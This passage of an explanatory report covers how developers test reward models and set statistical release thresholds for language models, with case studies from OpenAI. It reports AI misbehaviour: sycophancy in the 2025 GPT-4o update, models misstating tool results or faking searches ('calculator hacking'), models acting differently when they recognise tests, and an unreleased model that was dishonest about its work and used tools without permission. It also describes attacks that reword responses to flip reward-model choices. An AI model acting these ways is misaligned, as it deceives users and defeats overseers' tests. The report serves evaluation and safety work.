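Held-out accuracy tests the reward model on only one wording of each pair. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search for rewordings that keep the meaning but reverse the reward model's choice. The method finds the words in each response that most affect the score, has GPT-4o replace them with equivalents, and repeats this up to 15 times. A second method adds a warning such as "this response may be harmful" to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one.

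The table shows results on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. The flip rates cover only pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly.

| Reward model | Accuracy before changes | Flipped by rewording | Flipped by added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork, 4 billion parameters | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver, 7 billion parameters | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |

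The larger Skywork model scored 87% on RewardBench 2 in the same study, but it ranked only about 37% of all pairs correctly both before and after the rewording search. Training Beaver specifically for safety did not make it more stable.

These are worst-case figures, because the search looks for wordings that flip the model's choice. Random rewording would presumably flip far fewer. Some of the changes may also alter what a person would prefer. In one example, a calm reply about drinking became "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to", and a reader could reasonably dislike the tone. A warning that an answer may be harmful could also change a reader's preference, because it is a claim about the answer. But worst cases matter more for a reward model than for an ordinary classifier, because reinforcement learning also searches for high-scoring wording.

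For the larger Skywork model, a small correction trained on the model's internal features restored 81% of the choices flipped by added phrases but only about 21% of those flipped by rewording.

### Choosing a pass mark

A developer could require, for example, that the reward model's accuracy be within five percentage points of the best score that the raters' disagreement allows. The test should use new prompts and new raters. With 1,000 independent comparisons, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the lower end of that range, about 67%, should meet the requirement. The developer could also limit how often rewording changes the model's choice, with people checking that the rewordings are equivalent.

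An overall accuracy score would not reveal rare dangers, so high-stakes comparisons need a separate test and score. The overall score also would not reveal any bias the raters share, such as a preference for long answers.

To check for over-optimisation, the developer can run a best-of-n trial. The reward model picks the best of 4, 16, 64 and 256 responses to each prompt, and raters compare each pick with a randomly chosen response. If the picks' win rate stops rising or falls as n grows, higher scores no longer mean better answers. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence from the starting model than best-of-n to get the same improvement, but that the reward model's score relates to true quality in a similar way for both. The score at which the win rate peaks is therefore a better guide for training than the KL divergence.

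Best-of-n can miss problems that appear only in reinforcement learning, such as the mismatch between model families. A short training run with regular human comparisons would catch more of them, but the developer would still need a separate threshold for the finished model. A passing result also goes out of date. Meta's reward model lost accuracy within a month, so a developer who trains in rounds should repeat the test with fresh responses before each round.

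## Setting a statistical threshold for release

A reward model that passes its tests can still produce a poor language model, so the finished model needs its own test. A release threshold is the result the model must reach on that test before the developer releases it. The developer should decide five things before seeing any results: what to measure, which prompts to use, how good the model has to be, how large a chance of a false pass to accept, and what to do if the model fails. A false pass occurs when a model clears the threshold although its true performance is below the standard, and a false failure occurs when a model meets the standard but fails the test by chance.

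A complete rule might have raters compare the new model with the current one on a random sample of last month's prompts. The new model's true win rate must be at least 48%, and a model below that standard must have at most a 2.5% chance of passing. If the new model fails, the current one stays in use.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a clean result on test prompts puts no limit on the failure rate in real use unless the test prompts resemble those in real use. Kaur compared two public safety benchmarks with about 9,000 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The benchmarks may still resemble deliberate attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

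### Better, or not much worse

Suppose the developer wants to show that the new model is better, meaning that its win rate is above 50%. If the comparisons are independent and there are no ties, the number needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (difference from 50%)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided error rate of 5%, and the 0.84 from 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a true win rate of 52%, n is about 4,900 comparisons, and the new model has to win at least 51.4% of them to pass. An equally good model would pass 2.5% of the time, because half of the 5% covers errors in the other direction. A model with a true win rate of 52% would fail one time in five. Detecting a win rate of 55% takes about 800 comparisons, but detecting 51% takes 19,600.

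Often the new model doesn't have to be better, for example because it is cheaper to run. The developer can then use a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the new model is worse by more than a stated margin. Drug trials have long used such tests. In *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains that the test starts from the assumption that the new drug is worse by at least the margin, and the data have to rule this out. With a margin of 2 percentage points, the whole 95% confidence interval for the new model's win rate has to lie above 48%. If the two models are equally good, 4,900 comparisons again give an 80% chance of passing.

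| Comparisons | Observed win rate | 95% interval | Shown to be better? | Shown to be no more than 2 points worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,900 | 52% | 50.6–53.4% | Yes | Yes |
| 4,900 | 50% | 48.6–51.4% | No | Yes |
| 4,900 | 49% | 47.6–50.4% | No | No |
| 20,000 | 49% | 48.3–49.7% | No | Yes |

In the last row, the new model passes although it is measurably worse than the old one, a situation the FDA also describes for drugs. A developer who would be unhappy to release that model has chosen too wide a margin.

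Releasing a model unless the data show that it is significantly below the standard is a much weaker rule than requiring it to pass a non-inferiority test. A small test produces wide intervals, so almost any model can pass under the weaker rule. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) warns against a similar mistake, treating two methods as alike because the interval for their difference contains zero. Suppose the standard is a 48% win rate and the model's true win rate is 46%. With 200 comparisons, the model passes 92% of the time under the weaker rule and 0.6% of the time under the non-inferiority test.

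*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulated both rules with 32 situations and 512 examples of each. The candidate was slightly worse than allowed in one situation. The weak rule released it in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for non-inferiority. The weak rule did worse as the number of situations grew, because it used the usual correction for multiple tests, which makes each test less likely to flag a problem.

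Careless raters can also help a bad model pass a non-inferiority test. Suppose attentive raters would prefer the new model only 45% of the time, but half the raters click at random. The expected win rate rises to 47.5%, and the model will pass a large enough test with a margin of 3 points. The European Medicines Agency warns of this problem for drug trials in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), and notes that the problem doesn't make a false finding of superiority more likely. In the agency's view, the best trials include a placebo to show that the trial could have detected a difference. A developer can similarly mix in responses from an older, clearly weaker model. If raters don't prefer the current model to the older one by the usual amount, the test is not sensitive enough.

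The developer has to fix the margin before anyone sees results, or they can choose one that the model happens to meet. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) set a margin of 5 points before testing whether language models stay accurate when another model challenges their answers. The trained model passed, with an interval for its change in accuracy of −1.5 to +6.1 points, and the untrained model failed, with an interval of −28.8 to −13.5. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses 2 points and recommends a smaller margin where mistakes are especially serious, although halving the margin quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

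Small permitted losses add up over repeated releases. If each of ten successive models wins 48% of comparisons with the one before, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the tenth will win only 31% of comparisons with the original. Zhang, Wu and Qian suggest comparing every release with a fixed reference model or setting a limit on the total loss.

### Ruling out rare failures

The developer needs to know how often dangerous failures happen. If a model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials.

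The table, from Kaur, gives the chance that a model produces no failures at all.

| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model fails on none of them, that is good evidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 100, but almost no evidence that it is below 1 in 10,000. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates failures in use by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. At a million queries a day, even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 failures a day.

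Requiring zero failures also rejects many good models. A model that averages one failure in 20,000 trials fails half as often as a standard of 1 in 10,000 allows, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. The developer can allow some failures if it runs a larger test. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, or 105 with two. For 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, allowing one failure raises the requirement from 30,000 trials to about 47,000. Giving the model that fails once in 20,000 an 80% chance of passing would take about 194,000 trials, with up to 12 failures allowed.

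The permitted chance of error should depend on how bad each kind of error would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, and who regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator should then approve the model only if the results are at least 100 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1 in 100 and "safe" means half that, 915 trials without a failure are enough. If the rates are 1 in 10,000 and half that, the regulator needs about 92,000.

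A tougher test can need far fewer trials. Kaur imagines an expert attack campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One unsuccessful campaign provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts when the rate in question is 1 in 1,000. But a campaign of a hundred prompts counts as one trial, because the attacker adapts each prompt to the previous answers. The developer also has to estimate both success rates by trying the attack on models already known to be unsafe and safe.

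### Testing several candidates

Developers rarely test only one candidate. If each substandard candidate has a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance that at least one of ten independent candidates gets through is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly below standard. At least one passed in 97.5% of trials.

The simplest correction is to divide the permitted error by the number of candidates. With ten candidates, each may have a 0.5% chance of a false pass, which keeps the total chance of a false pass at or below 5% even if the candidates resemble one another. In the simulation, this correction reduced false releases to 3.0%. But to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, each candidate would need about 53,000 clean trials instead of 30,000.

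Choosing the best candidate on separate development prompts avoids that drawback, because the developer then runs the release test on only one model. The developer can also fix an order beforehand, test the candidates in that order at the full 5% level, and stop at the first failure. This also keeps the total chance of a false pass at 5%, but a poor candidate early in the order prevents the developer from testing better ones later in it.

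Even if a substandard model has only a 5% chance of passing, more than 5% of released models can be substandard. Suppose a developer tests 90 substandard models and 10 good ones, and the good ones pass 80% of the time. On average, 4.5 substandard models and 8 good ones pass, so 36% of the models that pass are substandard. Better candidates or a stricter threshold would lower that share.

### Related prompts and repeated raters

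All these figures assume independent trials. A model often succeeds or fails on prompts from the same source together, so a developer learns less from ten prompts about one document than from ten unrelated prompts. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) measured this effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The standard error was 1.34 points when Miller accounted for the shared passages, and 0.44 when he treated every question as independent. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to losing about nine tenths of the questions.

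The correction adds a term for pairs of results from the same source:

SE² = SE²(independent) + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − mean)(s_j − mean)

where s_i and s_j are the scores on two different prompts from one source, and the sum covers all such pairs in both orders. *evalci* (2026) is a software library that does this calculation, and *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a non-inferiority test for clustered data. For planning, the developer can multiply the required sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per source and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per source and a correlation of 0.1, the 4,900 comparisons become about 9,300.

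The standard error formula doesn't help when there are no failures, because the scores don't vary. A cautious solution is to count sources instead of prompts, so 30,000 clean prompts from 3,000 sources support a limit of 1 in 1,000. Kaur recommends a statistical model of the correlation, which can give a tighter limit.

Responses to the same prompt are also correlated. Anthropic sampled five Claude 2 responses to each of 328 prompts, and its model card reported harmful output on four of the prompts. Kaur calculates that between 0.3% and 3.1% of such prompts would produce a harmful response. Users receive individual responses, but the share of individual responses that were harmful cannot be calculated from the published numbers.

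Using the same raters repeatedly causes a similar problem. In the earlier example, the personal leanings of the 30 raters alone added an error of 1.1 points. If those 30 people judge the 4,900 comparisons, the standard error rises from 0.7 to 1.3 points, and an equally good model passes the 51.4% threshold about 14% of the time instead of 2.5%. The remedy is to use more raters and to calculate the error by resampling raters as well as prompts. When Pandita and colleagues calculated the error this way for 5,000 simulated ratings of chatbot safety, one p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.045, which is barely significant.

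### Automated graders

AI graders make 30,000 trials affordable, but their mistakes change the meaning of the result. If a grader flags a share d of true failures and wrongly flags a share f of acceptable responses, then

share flagged = f + (d − f) × true failure rate

Suppose the standard is a failure rate of 1%, and the grader catches 90% of failures but also flags 5% of good responses. The grader would flag 5.85% of responses from a model exactly at the standard. A developer who required fewer than 1% of responses to be flagged would reject even a perfect model. A grader that flags no good responses but misses 40% of failures causes the opposite error, because a model with a failure rate of 1.5% appears to have a rate of 0.9% and passes.

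In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) estimate d and f from a small set of responses that people have also labelled. They convert the standard with the formula above, then lower the pass mark to allow for chance and for uncertainty in both estimates. Suppose that, in the first example, people have labelled 100 failures and 900 good responses, and the grader assesses another 10,000. The corrected pass mark is about 4.6%. Even a perfect model would usually fail, because the grader would flag about 5% of its responses. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 900 good responses, so labelling more good responses would help more than another 10,000 automated grades. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines a few human labels with many automated ones to estimate the failure rate.

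For rare failures, it is better to have people check everything the grader flags. This removes false alarms, but it doesn't find the failures the grader misses. If the grader catches 80% of failures, the developer needs about 37,500 trials with no confirmed failures, instead of 30,000, to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. This assumes the grader also catches 80% of the new model's failures, which may look different from those in the labelled set.

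### Early looks and reused prompts

A developer who checks the results every day and stops once the new model is significantly ahead has many chances to mistake a lucky result for a real improvement. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulated six equally accurate models and examined the rankings 200 times during each test. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false claim in 30% to 51% of the tests. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) found the same problem in 1,000 simulations of random choices between two options that ran a significance test after every ten respondents.

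One correction is to fix the number of comparisons in advance and check the result once, at the end. Another is to use an anytime-valid test, which allows a check after every comparison. In a simple version, the developer starts with an imaginary dollar and bets 4% of the current total on the new model before each comparison. A win multiplies the total by 1.04 and a loss by 0.96. If the new model's true win rate is 50% or less, the total can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The developer can therefore pass the model as soon as the total reaches $20 and keep the risk of a false pass within that limit.

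If the true win rate is 52%, the betting test takes about 3,700 comparisons on average, though about one test in ten needs more than twice as many. A test with a fixed sample size and the same 5% limit needs about 3,900 comparisons for an 80% chance of passing. The best bet size depends on the unknown win rate, so Khosravi and Huo average over several sizes.

Tuning a model on the test prompts is another way of trying many candidates. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions, all as good as the current model, and compares each with the current model 4,900 times. The highest observed win rate will average about 51.3%, and there is a 40% chance that at least one version reaches 51.4%. Testing the top-scoring version on new prompts reduces the chance of a false pass to 2.5%.

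Zhang, Wu and Qian therefore separate development from release. The developer can search and tune freely on one set of prompts, but must then freeze a single candidate and test it once on a second set. If the candidate fails, the old model stays in use, and a repaired version needs new test prompts unless the developer set a plan for repeated tests at the start. Prompts from the failed test can still serve as development data, so the main extra work is collecting a new test set.

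### One average or several thresholds

A dangerous model can still pass a correct test of its average failure rate. Suppose 1% of prompts ask about doses of medicine. The old model fails on 1% of those and 2% of everything else. The new model fails on 20% of the dose questions and 1.5% of the rest. The average failure rate falls from 1.99% to 1.69%, even though dose answers fail 20 times as often. In a random sample of 4,900 prompts, about ten dose failures would be easy to miss among 83 failures in all.

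A severity-weighted score would detect this. If a dose failure counts 99 times as much as an ordinary one, the score rises from 3.0 to 21.3 points of harm per 100 responses. But improvements in one situation can still offset harm in another. If dose failures doubled to 2% while routine failures fell to 0.9%, the score would improve slightly. The score is also noisy, because one dose failure in 4,900 random prompts adds 2 points, and the old model would show no dose failures in 61% of such tests. The developer can reduce the noise by testing extra dose prompts and weighting the result by their share of use.

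People may also disagree about which failures are severe. The translators in the study by Riley and colleagues marked each error as major or minor, and the researchers suspect that some translators considered errors major that others considered minor.

Separate thresholds prevent a strong result in one situation from offsetting a weak result in another. They also don't require the correction for multiple comparisons that testing several candidates does. A substandard model falls short in at least one situation and has at most a 5% chance of passing that situation's test, so its chance of passing every test is also at most 5%.

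Requiring a model to pass every test causes more false failures. If a good model has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has only about a 1% chance of passing them all. For an 80% chance of passing them all, it needs a 98.9% chance of passing each. If the margin is 5 points and the new model equals the old one in every situation, reaching 98.9% takes about 1,800 comparisons per situation, or 36,000 in total.

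Zhang, Wu and Qian ran into this problem when they updated a small network that reads handwritten digits. They set a separate threshold for each digit, with a tolerance of 3 points and 35 to 37 test images per digit. Every candidate failed, including some that raised average accuracy from 94.8% to as much as 95.7%. Their test is strict because it makes few assumptions about the scores. Its general formula would require an improvement of about 38 points with 36 images, which is impossible for a network that is already about 95% accurate.

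| Rule | False passes it invites | False failures it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency-weighted average | Serious harm in a rare situation, offset by small gains in common ones | A model that is safer in rare situations but slightly worse at routine tasks |
| Separate thresholds | Harm in a situation that nobody listed, or small losses everywhere | A good model that is unlucky in one of many situations |
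| Severity-weighted score | Serious harm offset by enough minor gains, or harm with too low a weight | A good model with one or two unlucky high-stakes failures |

A sensible compromise is to test the average for general quality and add separate thresholds for the few situations where a failure would be serious. Testing the average also catches a model that is slightly worse everywhere but within every margin. A severity-weighted score is more useful for choosing between candidates on development prompts, where a mistake matters less.

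Each high-stakes situation needs a targeted sample. Showing that the model fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 dose prompts takes about 3,000 of them with no failures, and a random sample of use would have to contain 300,000 prompts to include that many. If the developer can't find or write enough realistic dose prompts, the test can't support the claim, and the model could refuse such questions or pass them to a person until better evidence is available.

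## How release tests have worked in practice

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update had done well in automated tests, and the users who tried it in advance liked it. On April 28 the company began withdrawing it because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update came to be released.

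### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI built such updates by testing many small changes separately and then combining them into a single model for a final evaluation. This one changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent information, among other things. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

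For example, suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the clicks score the flattering one 2 points higher. If the clicks have 20% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2, or 0.4 points. If they have 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points. If β is 0.1 and the starting model gives both answers equally often, the 20% weight makes the honest answer about 55 times as common as the flattering one, while the 40% weight makes the flattering answer about 7 times as common as the honest one.

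OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company did not report an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much the clicks contributed. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations also made the sycophancy worse.

The weighting explains why the model became sycophantic, but not why OpenAI released it. The company had four main ways of checking an update:

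- Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good.
- Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, mainly to track progress.
- In an A/B test, which gives the new model to some users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, a small number of users seemed to like the update.
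- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The company trusted the good numbers over the testers' vague doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

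The A/B test was weak evidence because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI judged A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. If training teaches a model to earn approving clicks, more approving clicks in the test show only that the training worked. A test with ten times as many users would have been just as misleading, only with a smaller margin of error. It would also have missed slower effects. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published during the rollback, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

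A direct test would have taken little effort. If the old model gave sycophantic answers to 5% of a set of test prompts and the new one to 10%, about 430 answers from each model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could have detected the increase whether the cause was the clicks, the memory or something else.

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

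OpenAI then changed its rules so that hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems can block a release, even if the A/B test looks good and the only evidence of a problem is an indirect measurement or testers' impressions. The company also added sycophancy tests, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

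### Replaying real conversations

A sycophancy test helps only if someone has thought of sycophancy. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which depends less on such foresight. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
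2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated search of these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have an AI grader count each kind of misbehaviour, using fixed instructions. The share of replies it flags is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

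The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying information and included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply to only part of the models' use.

They compared the method with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism. Every model had a failure rate of 0% on those prompts, so they couldn't predict a change in either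 direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

The table shows forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model's actual rate | Forecast | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
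| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts would have been very useful before release, but the last two would have been falsely reassuring. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts for three releases. The error was a factor of 21 for calculator hacking, in which the model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

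It is unclear whether the method would have caught the 2025 problem. Of the 20 tracked behaviours, encouraging emotional reliance is among the closest to sycophancy, and the method forecast only a third of its true rate. The automated search might have detected flattery without a specific grader. When the researchers ran it on simulated conversations for GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, which was new in that model. This is encouraging, but it is only one success, found in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common.

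### Forecasts on the record

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. After seeing the results, they found and corrected two errors in the figures they were comparing the simulation with, and both corrections made the simulation look less impressive.

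In the final analysis, the simulation did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It was closer than the challenging prompts for 6 of 9 behaviours (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not count this as confirmation because they had seen the outcomes before they made the corrections. The original March forecasts, the only ones registered before release, were not significantly better than either alternative.

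The researchers point out that many rates hardly changed between the two models, so a prediction of "no change" is hard to beat. For the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than that prediction in 8. But a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change. The best reason to use the simulation is that, unlike an assumption of no change, it can sometimes warn of a large change, as it did for tool results.

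Outsiders can run a rougher version of the test on public data. When the researchers tried 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An independent auditor could use this method to check a developer's forecasts, at least for ordinary chat.

### Rare harms and live tools

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 had sent just one message a week, a failure at that rate would have happened 2,500 times a week.

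The researchers can rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only at higher rates. For GPT-5.4, they had about 700,000 real conversations and assumed that their search would find any new misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, they could rule it out only at rates above about 1 in 35,000.

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones. Even one occurrence could matter if the failure helps someone build a weapon. Developers therefore also need targeted tests, such as expert attacks on the model, which look for failures in situations chosen to make them likely. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and then correcting for the imbalance, much as importance weights do. But this fails if a new model has abilities or tools that were not used in the old conversations.

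Tools also make ordinary failures harder to forecast. An AI agent that writes software may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Testing an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. The researchers instead had another AI model simulate the tools, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, past tool results and read-only versions of online services.

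The test covered about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. An AI judge saw one real and one simulated continuation of each task and tried to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, which is about what guessing would produce. This shows that the simulation looks realistic to one AI judge, but not how well it predicts how often an agent will do damage.

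For the ChatGPT forecasts, the researchers checked the simulation by having GPT-5.4 answer messages its users had already sent it. The rates of misbehaviour should have matched those in real use, but for some behaviours they were far off. Without these mismatches, the largest forecasting error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the simulation's software and ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed it.

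### When a model recognises the test

Some models can detect when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only in tests can pass any release threshold, and adding more prompts of the same kind won't reveal the problem. Replaying real conversations removes many of the clues that a prompt is a test.

Williams and colleagues examined whether GPT-5.2 could tell that it was being tested. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, and used AI monitors to search the original model's written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about being tested or overseen.

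| Conversations | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning considers oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.02% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.01% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The first column needs careful interpretation because the copy seems to have relied on obvious clues such as exam-style questions, and a model that recognises an exam question won't necessarily behave differently. More worryingly, the monitors judged that thoughts about oversight influenced the model's decisions far more in the scheming and cheating tests than in real or simulated use. But monitors can find only what a model writes down, so low figures don't prove that the model was unaware.

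The comparison also favored the simulation, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations in which it had written the earlier replies. Before a real release, the candidate has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote those replies, and it might notice that they aren't its own.

### The model OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools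 and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

In an average over all qualities, the gains in writing and task completion could have hidden these problems. OpenAI in effect treated honesty and staying within permission as separate requirements. The decision also fits the rules it adopted after the GPT-4o update. In early 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress. Sixteen months after the rule change, deception was one of its two reasons for holding back a model.

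Jain described a decline from the previous model, and "the bar" may have been a number fixed in advance or a judgment made after seeing the results. Nobody can know how much harm the model would have done, which makes release decisions hard to learn from. Millions of people see the mistake when a bad model passes, as in April 2025, but nobody outside finds out when a developer wrongly holds back a good one, and the developer may never be sure either. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

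OpenAI no longer applies such checks only at public release. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, sets out three stages. Researchers first contain models in isolated environments, then test their alignment and monitor them closely when employees use them, and finally add protections against misuse and misalignment for public release. This makes sense for agents, since a model that exceeds its permissions can damage the developer's own systems before customers use it.

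### What developers have committed to

OpenAI's best-known release rule covers dangerous abilities, such as those useful for cyberattacks. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with a "High" level of such an ability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

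Even the ability levels are described in words. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains why the company judged in September 2026 that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools, the model could find new security flaws in "many well-protected systems" and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each stage. Tests can inform that judgment, but someone has to decide what counts as "many" or "well-protected". OpenAI could still release a model that had reached this level, but it needed stronger safeguards first.

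Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework after the Hugging Face breach.

Other developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have published similar policies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes what they share in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They include a commitment to halt development if "capabilities of concern" appear before the appropriate safeguards are ready. They also cover when to test, how to avoid underestimating a model's abilities, and who oversees compliance. METR notes that each policy is different, but a commitment in these terms requires someone to judge which abilities are concerning and which safeguards are appropriate. It also barely covers models that flatter their users.

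In OpenAI's published account of deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues say that the estimated rates of everyday behaviour can inform a release decision, but they do not name a rate that should prevent a release. The rule that OpenAI announced after the GPT-4o update relies even more openly on judgment, because testers' impressions can block a release.

Another approach is to require a written argument that a model is safe, with evidence for each step. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power call this a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documents before the most advanced reinforcement learning runs can continue. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration. A safety case can combine a measured failure rate with expert findings and safeguards, but someone still has to decide whether the argument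 is good enough.

### Fixed thresholds or expert discretion

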